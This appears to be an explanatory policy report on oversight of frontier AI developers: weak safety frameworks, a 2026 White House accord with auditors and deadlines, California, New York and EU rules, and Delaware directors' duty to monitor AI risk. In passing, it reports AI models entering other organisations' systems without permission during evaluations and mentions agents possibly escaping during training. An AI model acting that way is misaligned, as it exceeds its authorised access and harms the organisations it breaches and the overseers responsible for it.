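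These scores reflect what companies have put in writing, and their conduct can be better or worse than that. OpenAI was among the companies that scored nothing for a risk executive, although it had employed heads of preparedness. Anthropic scored highly for a post whose holder is also its chief science officer, which American standards for large national banks would not allow. The researchers say that they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and that scoring involved some subjective judgement.

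Even where a framework covers an important action, such as pausing development, companies often qualify the commitment with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better for helping a company improve than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

Three of the largest developers have issued new documents since then, but little has changed. Google has stopped naming the councils that might approve its response to a dangerous capability, which would probably lower its score. OpenAI now requires staff to write down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but the chief executive still decides. Anthropic has set out careful rules for outside reviewers, but it recommends some of its strictest safeguards to the industry without committing to follow them if other developers don't. None of these changes creates an internal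 audit team or a risk executive with no stake in research.

A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes. SaferAI found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. If a company keeps no public record of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

Forbidding revisions would be worse, because a rule from 2023 might require a company to run tests that are no longer very informative. The main danger is that a developer will change a rule when a particular model is about to break it. The developer could address this by promising not to apply a relaxed rule to any model it has already begun to test. Its executives could still rewrite the framework, but they would have to do so before they knew which launch the old version would have delayed.

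### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Accord is therefore not limited to future systems far more intelligent than people.

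*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What the company agrees to do | Similar arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour in training and in use, and make sure they do not hack into systems | OpenAI's automated alerts |
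| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that colleagues fix the problems they reveal | The second line in the Three Lines Model |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that problems get fixed | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |

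The promise about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

None of the four layers includes an explicit power to hold back a model. A committee that must make sure problems get fixed could reasonably claim it needs that power, but a chief executive could just as easily reply that the company will fix the problem after launch.

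Calling a committee "independent" would also mean different things at different companies. At OpenAI, the SSC belongs to the non-profit that appoints the company's directors. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee would consist of directors whom Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk can replace.

### Dates without penalties

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced several, after the companies met the administration's AI task force.

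| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Even a rapid internal audit usually takes six to eight weeks, so an auditor who started on 31 December and worked at that speed would finish in mid- or late February. The board committee may therefore review compliance before it has any audit findings.

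Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and receive the first report a year later. The promise about the board is even looser. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet.

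The White House has announced no penalty for missing any of these dates. The companies also did not agree to publish what their auditors find, so an outsider may learn only that an auditor exists.

### The argument over the Accord

In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg justifies the Accord by saying that the companies want customers and the American public to know that the technology works as intended, and that several layers of auditing and oversight will help. He presents the Accord as a start that the whole industry could accept, not "the only thing that we will ever do".

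A better argument for the agreement is that it sets a common minimum. A company that alone submits to auditors may lose time to rivals that don't. If all six hire auditors by the same date, none gains much by holding out. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The agreement could help most at companies whose own frameworks commit them to little. At Alphabet, it would give AI researchers a route to independent directors that Google's framework does not guarantee.

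The Accord was also quick, with its first deadlines falling about three months after the signing. Few legislatures could act that fast on a subject this technical.

Tom Wheeler, writing for the Brookings Institution, argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company could, for instance, have an auditor examine the filters that block weapons requests but not the training runs in which an agent might escape. Desai adds that an auditor may have helped design the controls under review.

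The signatories and the White House also seem to disagree about what comes next. The Accord acknowledges that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took Sacks to mean that the job was done. If that view prevails, the Accord could delay stronger rules, a serious drawback given that nobody can enforce its four layers.

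Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The Accord may also have some indirect legal force. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made earlier commitments to the White House in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, could use the documents produced under those commitments as evidence. The same reasoning might apply to a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one, though it would be much harder to apply to a company that hired an auditor and gave them little to do.

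The 2023 commitments also show that a company can do almost anything without clearly breaking a vague pledge. The companies promised rigorous internal and external testing of their models. When OpenAI's testers complained two years later that they had only days to do their work, nobody could show that the company had broken its promise, because the pledge did not specify how long testing should take or what it had to cover. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* had warned that the process might become "a narrow compliance exercise".

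The Accord is easier to check than the 2023 pledges because it sets dates. By February, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and when its board committee met. A refusal to answer would be informative, though the company would face no penalty for it.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has legally required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. In the framework, they must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, how they use outside assessors, how test results and safeguards affect their decisions to release a model, and how they manage danger from models they use only internally.

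The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that will ensure the company does all this, but the law lets the company choose them. It does not require a risk executive, an internal audit team or a board committee, so a developer that accurately describes a weak arrangement can comply.

The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. This partly answers SaferAI's complaint about unexplained retreats, but the company can publish the explanation after the change has taken effect. On a schedule like the 27 days OpenAI took with GPT-6 Astra, a company could relax a rule, release the model the old rule would have delayed, and publish its reasons a few days later, within the deadline.

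Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. The phrase "as appropriate" adds to the difficulty, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the company's choice was inappropriate. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how the company carries out its framework. This ban may be more useful to a prosecutor, who can compare a statement such as "our auditors reviewed this" with the records.

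Which document counts as the framework may also matter. When it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) said the older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. If only the newer document counts, OpenAI may not be fined under the framework duty for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one. This could affect, for example, the rule that OpenAI halt further development of a Critical model, which the company applied more narrowly to Astra.

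New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill lawmakers originally passed set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. It also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on disclosure instead.

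New York added a dedicated overseer, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks, so its staff are used to asking who is responsible for a risk and who checks that person's work. They are not required to ask AI developers the same questions, but they would know how to evaluate the answers.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union goes further into how a developer should organise itself. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and show that it does in some other way. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

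In that chapter, signatories commit to defining who is responsible for what in systemic risk at every level of the company, and to giving those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also describes a model arrangement, and a company that adopts it is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
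| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Managing the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar person, with an internal audit team and outside help where appropriate |

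This is close to the Three Lines Model with a board committee added. It also bars the executive who creates the risk from being the one who monitors it, a point most developers leave open. Neither Anthropic's RSO nor Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety at OpenAI, would fit the monitoring role. Either company could comply by giving the duty to somebody else, or argue that a different arrangement works as well.

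The requirement for computing power is just as practical. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the processors that the company had publicly promised it. Had such a rule existed, the team could have pointed to it, and a regulator could have asked how many processors the team had requested and how many it got.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that ignores the Code is not automatically breaking the Act, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complies.

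An example shows how these fines differ in scale. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could break one rule to avoid a six-week delay that would cost it $2 billion.

| Where it breaks the rule | Highest fine | Share of the money saved |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.05% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.05% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.15% |
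| European Union | €600 million | About a third |

None of these fines would outweigh the gain, even if the company were certain to pay, so the American fines alone would not deter an executive who cares only about money. A fine also brings an investigation, bad publicity and questions from customers, which may cost far more. An order to withdraw the model would deter that executive, because the company would lose the launch it had broken the rule to save.

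### Pending bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which is yet law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would reach further into a developer's organisation than any state law does, because the evaluators would see the work without depending on the company for pay or promotion. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would not regulate internal decisions but would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the chief executive's consent would no longer be enough. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

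### Checks or paperwork

A written duty to be audited is not always enough. The law in Gujarat required yearly audits of factories, but the reports missed most of the violations until researchers changed how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked. The Accord also requires an audit, but it lets each company choose the auditor and set the fee.

According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day OpenAI's president signed the Accord that executives there had dismissed warnings about safety from inside the company. This was months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI already had a published framework, an advisory group and a board committee with the power to delay a release. These arrangements apparently did not ensure that the warnings led to action in time. The report does not prove that the arrangements were worthless, because executives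 at any large company dismiss some warnings, often rightly.

Written duties have worked better where an outsider with legal powers could check whether a specific promise had been kept. British regulators could fine TSB's former chief information officer, and American drug inspectors could object to the release of a single batch of lidocaine cream. In both cases the duty belonged to a named person or unit whose work left records, and someone the company had not chosen read them.

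By this standard, the European Code comes closest to a real check. It describes specific roles, and the Commission can demand the evidence. California and New York have outside enforcers, who must work largely with promises that the companies wrote themselves. The Accord sets specific dates but has no outside enforcer. Its auditors report to the board committee, so the public has to rely on directors to act on what they read.

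Written rules can still be useful inside a company. An evaluator who objects to a rushed launch is in a stronger position if they can point to a published rule, and under SB 53 a breach of that rule may give them grounds for a protected report. It is also obvious when management changes a written rule.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also encourages them to make vague ones. A company that promises four weeks of testing can be caught if it stops after three, while one that promises "appropriate" testing is almost safe from prosecution. Nobody has shown that this is why Google stopped naming its councils, but a lawyer reading SB 53 would have had little reason to keep the names in.

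Lawmakers could reduce this problem without telling developers how to run themselves. They could require each framework to state who approves a release, who can stop it, which executive monitors the risk, what else that executive runs, and when an auditor last reported to the board. A company could still disclose weak arrangements, but an attorney general could use an organisation chart or meeting minutes to prove that an answer was false. It would be very hard to prove that Google had failed to use an "appropriate governance function".

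## Directors' legal duty to watch over risk

Directors at most large AI developers have a legal duty under Delaware law to make an honest effort to watch over their company. A court can order directors who knowingly fail to do so to pay the company for its losses. The duty is older than any AI statute, and no safety framework can remove it. It applies at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, because the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties.

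### Two ways to breach the duty

In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no reason for suspicion did not have to set up a system for finding wrongdoing. The Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, took a stricter view in the 1996 Caremark case. Stockholders in Caremark International, a healthcare company, claimed that its directors should have known that employees were breaking a federal law against paying for patient referrals. The court only had to decide whether to approve a settlement, but it also wrote that directors must make sure their company has a reasonable system for bringing them important information. Lawyers still call a suit over poor oversight a Caremark claim.

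In *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the duty and set out two ways to breach it. Directors can utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can have a system and consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring warning signs ("red flags"). Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job, which is a form of bad faith and worse than gross carelessness.

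In *Stone*, stockholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had not reported suspicious transactions. The bank's controls had failed, but a board committee had reviewed the reporting programme every quarter and the officer in charge had briefed the directors every year. The stockholders also accepted that no red flags had reached the board. Holland upheld the dismissal of the suit because the stockholders were treating a bad outcome as proof of bad faith.

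### Why most claims fail

The Caremark court called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. It thought the difficulty probably benefited stockholders, because it made qualified people more willing to serve as directors.

Directors who are merely careless rarely have to pay damages. A Delaware company's charter can exempt them from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, so a stockholder at a company with this exemption has to prove bad faith to recover any money from them.

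The claim also belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to sue. A stockholder who wants to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, must first ask the board to sue or give specific reasons why the board could not decide impartially. Most suits end at this stage, before the stockholder can question any witnesses.

In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial. Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, called it perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to get that far. The parties settled on the second day, so the judge never ruled.

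### Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream

In 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed its plants and had to raise money on poor terms. A stockholder sued, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Supreme Court reversed that decision, calling food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream.

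According to the complaint, Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, but none appeared in the board's minutes. The only time the directors discussed sanitation in 2014, they heard that an outside audit had gone well. They first discussed listeria two days after a limited recall in February 2015, and left the response to management. A month later they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

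The directors argued that regulators regularly inspected the plants, that employees had safety manuals and that managers reported to the board on operations. Strine replied that the inspections and manuals showed only that management was following standard rules. Managers probably mention operations at every company's board meetings, so if such reports were enough to satisfy the duty, it would mean nothing.

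To pursue the claim against two of Blue Bell's executives, the stockholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes. The lower court had counted only seven, so the claim depended on one more director. Strine added W.J. Rankin, who had spent 28 years at the company and owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Gratitude, as well as money, can therefore compromise a director's independence. This matters at AI developers where directors and founders have known each other for years.

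The stockholder's best evidence came from board records, which Delaware lets stockholders inspect before they sue. In 2025 the state's legislature limited these inspections mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. A stockholder of an AI developer could probably find out whether directors discussed a dangerous test result, but might not see the messages where the testers argued about it.

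### Boeing's board

Stockholders made a similar argument after the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, let their claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. Like Strine, she had to assume that the stockholders' allegations were true, so neither ruling found any director liable.

| | AmSouth (2006) | Blue Bell (2019) | Boeing (2021) |
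|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Audit committee oversaw the programme | None for food safety | None directly responsible for aircraft safety |
| Regular agenda | Quarterly reviews and yearly briefings | None | None |
| Way for problems to reach the board | Set reporting duties, which employees did not always follow | None | Occasional reports, mostly favourable |
| Ruling | Claim dismissed | Claim could proceed | Claim could proceed |

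Boeing's directors also faced a claim that they had ignored a red flag: the first crash, in October 2018, less than five months before the second. They treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and did not investigate the aircraft's safety for themselves.

The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint a director with safety or engineering expertise and to create an ombudsman programme for employees' concerns. The directors paid none of the money themselves, so the settlement punished them less than its size suggests.

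On 13 August 2026, Zurn dismissed a later set of oversight claims against Boeing's current and former directors and employees, stressing the deference that courts owe to directors (Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, 2026). The earlier ruling had not made the legal test easier to meet. But claims can still survive. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reported a decision that directors and senior officers may breach the duty by failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work.

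### Executives owe the duty too

In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time that a company's officers, meaning its senior executives, also have a duty of oversight. McDonald's stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, its former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored widespread sexual harassment and took part in it. The court reasoned partly that directors depend on officers for timely information (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, 2023).

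An officer's duty normally covers only their own area, though the court thought an officer might have to report a sufficiently serious warning from outside it. An accountable executive at an AI developer who knowingly kept a dangerous finding from the board could therefore be liable. So could a head of research who came across the same finding and withheld it, if it was serious enough. Evaluators below the rank of officer probably would not be liable.

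The McDonald's case also shows that the officer's duty may have little practical effect. Goodwin's *McDonald's Part Two* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors on 1 March 2023. According to Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023), the claims against Fairhurst then failed too. Because the directors faced no serious claim themselves, they could decide whether the company should sue him. An executive who keeps the board's confidence may therefore never be sued, even when the case against them is strong.

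### From ice cream to AI

No Delaware court has decided whether this duty covers catastrophic AI risk. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Directors must make an honest effort to monitor the risks that are most central to their company's business.
2. Catastrophic risk is one of these at a frontier developer.
3. The directors therefore need a way to learn about dangerous models, and must respond to serious warnings.
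4. If they knowingly fail to do this and the company suffers a loss, they can be made to pay for it.

The rulings on Blue Bell and Boeing support the first step, at least for legal compliance and product safety. The second step is strong for OpenAI and Anthropic, which, like Blue Bell, depend mainly on one kind of product. Both AI companies have also published frameworks describing how their models could contribute to a catastrophe, so their directors could hardly claim they were never told that this risk was important. The second step is weaker for Alphabet, where a lawyer could say that search and advertising are more central to the business.

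Legal commentators broadly accept that the duty can extend to AI. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) advises directors that the duty applies particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk, and Meson's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that even deciding to build or deploy AI triggers it. Much of this writing concerns ordinary companies that use AI. The case for applying the duty should be stronger for a company that builds frontier models, because its whole business depends on them.

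Most developers would not find the third step hard to satisfy. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so a claim that either company had no system at all would almost certainly fail. However, OpenAI's committee belongs to the non-profit, while stockholders would sue the directors of the business. Those directors could rely on the committee's work, but they would be safer if they regularly received its findings.

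A stockholder would have a better chance of showing that directors had ignored a warning. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies evidence that the monitoring itself is failing as a kind of warning especially relevant to AI developers. Directors cannot consciously ignore an alert that never came, but if they learn that automated monitors are missing incidents and keep relying on them, a court could infer bad faith. Even a fall in the number of alerts may be a reason for the board to ask questions.

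Anthropic's long delay in noticing the false murder tip was a warning of this kind. The company responded with new precautions, which would make bad faith very hard to prove. Bad faith would be easier to prove if the directors had read about the delay, asked for nothing and then learned that the same monitors had missed a second, more damaging incident.

Safety advocates can easily overlook that this duty requires directors to monitor risk but not to make good decisions about it. If a board reads the evaluators' warnings, discusses them honestly and approves the launch anyway, a court will usually treat the launch as a business decision and refuse to second-guess it. The duty is therefore more useful for getting warnings to the board than for controlling what directors do with them.

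### Legal compliance and business risk

Delaware's judges have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a lawful business. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors, although the bank had lost billions on subprime mortgages. The court did not want to punish them for failing to see how badly a lawful investment could go. A judge might treat a disaster at an AI developer the same way if a criminal used its model to build a weapon and the developer had broken no law.

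Until recently, few laws set safety rules for AI developers. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that the law gives directors a baseline in other areas. For example, a listed company must have an independent audit committee with a written charter, and directors who meet such requirements can reasonably expect not to be accused of an utter failure of oversight. AI regulation is too fragmented to give them the same reassurance.

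California's SB 53 weakens both objections. A large developer that skips a test promised in its framework may now be breaking the law, so its directors have a legal compliance risk to monitor, which is much closer to the duty's traditional subject. New York's law will have a similar effect from January 2027. The model arrangement in the European Code does not bind American courts, but it could also give them an idea of what a reasonable system looks like.

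The new statutes could also make deliberate violations far more costly. Holland's examples of bad faith include acting with intent to break the law, and it is no defence that the crime would have been profitable. Suppose directors know that skipping a required test is illegal but approve it because the fine is far smaller than the cost of a delay. If the launch then goes wrong, stockholders could try to recover the company's losses from the directors, including lost customers and payments to victims. Those losses could be thousands of times larger than the fine. Vague frameworks would protect the directors here too.

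SB 53's quarterly reports on employees' concerns could also count against directors. Once a specific warning is in the board's papers, directors can no longer say that no red flag reached them. Asking not to receive the reports to avoid this risk would be even stronger evidence of bad faith.

However, a board could monitor compliance with a weak framework perfectly and still know little about whether its models are safe.

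### Losses to the company and losses to everyone else

Stockholders in a derivative suit seek to recover what the company lost. At Blue Bell, that loss was a fairly good proxy for public harm, because the listeria outbreak killed customers and nearly ruined the business. It would be a poor proxy in a catastrophe, because the harm to the public could far exceed the value of the company, which is the most the company can lose.

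Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and a launch carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost society $500 billion in total. The expected loss is $1 billion for the company and $5 billion for society. If a $2 billion delay would remove the danger, a board that counted only the company's loss would launch, while one that counted society's would wait.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors can lawfully delay a risky launch. If they go ahead, the public cannot sue them for that decision, and stockholders may not want to if the launch raised the share price and nothing went wrong.

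Courts also usually become involved only after the harm is done. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings came after people had died, and no settlement could compensate for a disaster that killed millions. The duty can help prevent harm only if directors change their behaviour because they fear a suit. Insurance reduces that fear, though insurers could partly restore it by charging more to cover a board with no safety committee, or by refusing to cover it.

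The duty may therefore do the most good when incidents are smaller. After a hacking incident during testing, a developer might lose some customers and a few million dollars, which is enough for a stockholder to allege a loss. Even an unsuccessful suit could lead directors to ask whether they would have heard about something worse. But suits that were too easy to bring would encourage directors to collect paperwork for their defence instead of asking difficult questions.

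### The cases so far

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors had failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Stockholders have begun to sue over AI, but the known cases concern more familiar kinds of harm.

On 24 April 2026 a stockholder sued 14 current and former directors and officers of Adobe over the company's use of copyrighted material in AI. The complaint alleged that Adobe's share price had fallen by more than 25 per cent after the first copyright suits, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026). Another stockholder sued Microsoft's directors and officers on 30 June over similar matters. According to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026), that case shows how a copyright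 dispute, which directors' insurance would not typically cover, can become a claim that the insurance might cover.

A stockholder could adapt these complaints fairly easily after a safety incident, replacing the copyright suits with a regulator's investigation or claims from victims. It would be harder to show that the directors knew they were neglecting the danger.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI alleged a breach of charitable trust, so it did not test this duty either. Verfassungsblog (2026) quoted the judge as saying that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of AI."

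Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave it many new stockholders who might bring such a claim, but a stockholder in a derivative suit generally must have owned shares when the alleged failure happened. Someone who bought at the listing, for example, could not normally sue over how the board supervised a model released the previous summer.

### Companies outside Delaware

These rulings do not bind some developers. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state, whose courts often look to Delaware for guidance but do not have to follow it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas courts have decided far fewer cases about directors' oversight.

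Texas also changed its law in 2025 to let listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, for stockholders who bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 per cent stake would be worth $30 billion. Small investors could combine their shares to reach the threshold, but a founder who controlled such a company would face little risk of a suit from the kind of stockholder who sued Blue Bell.
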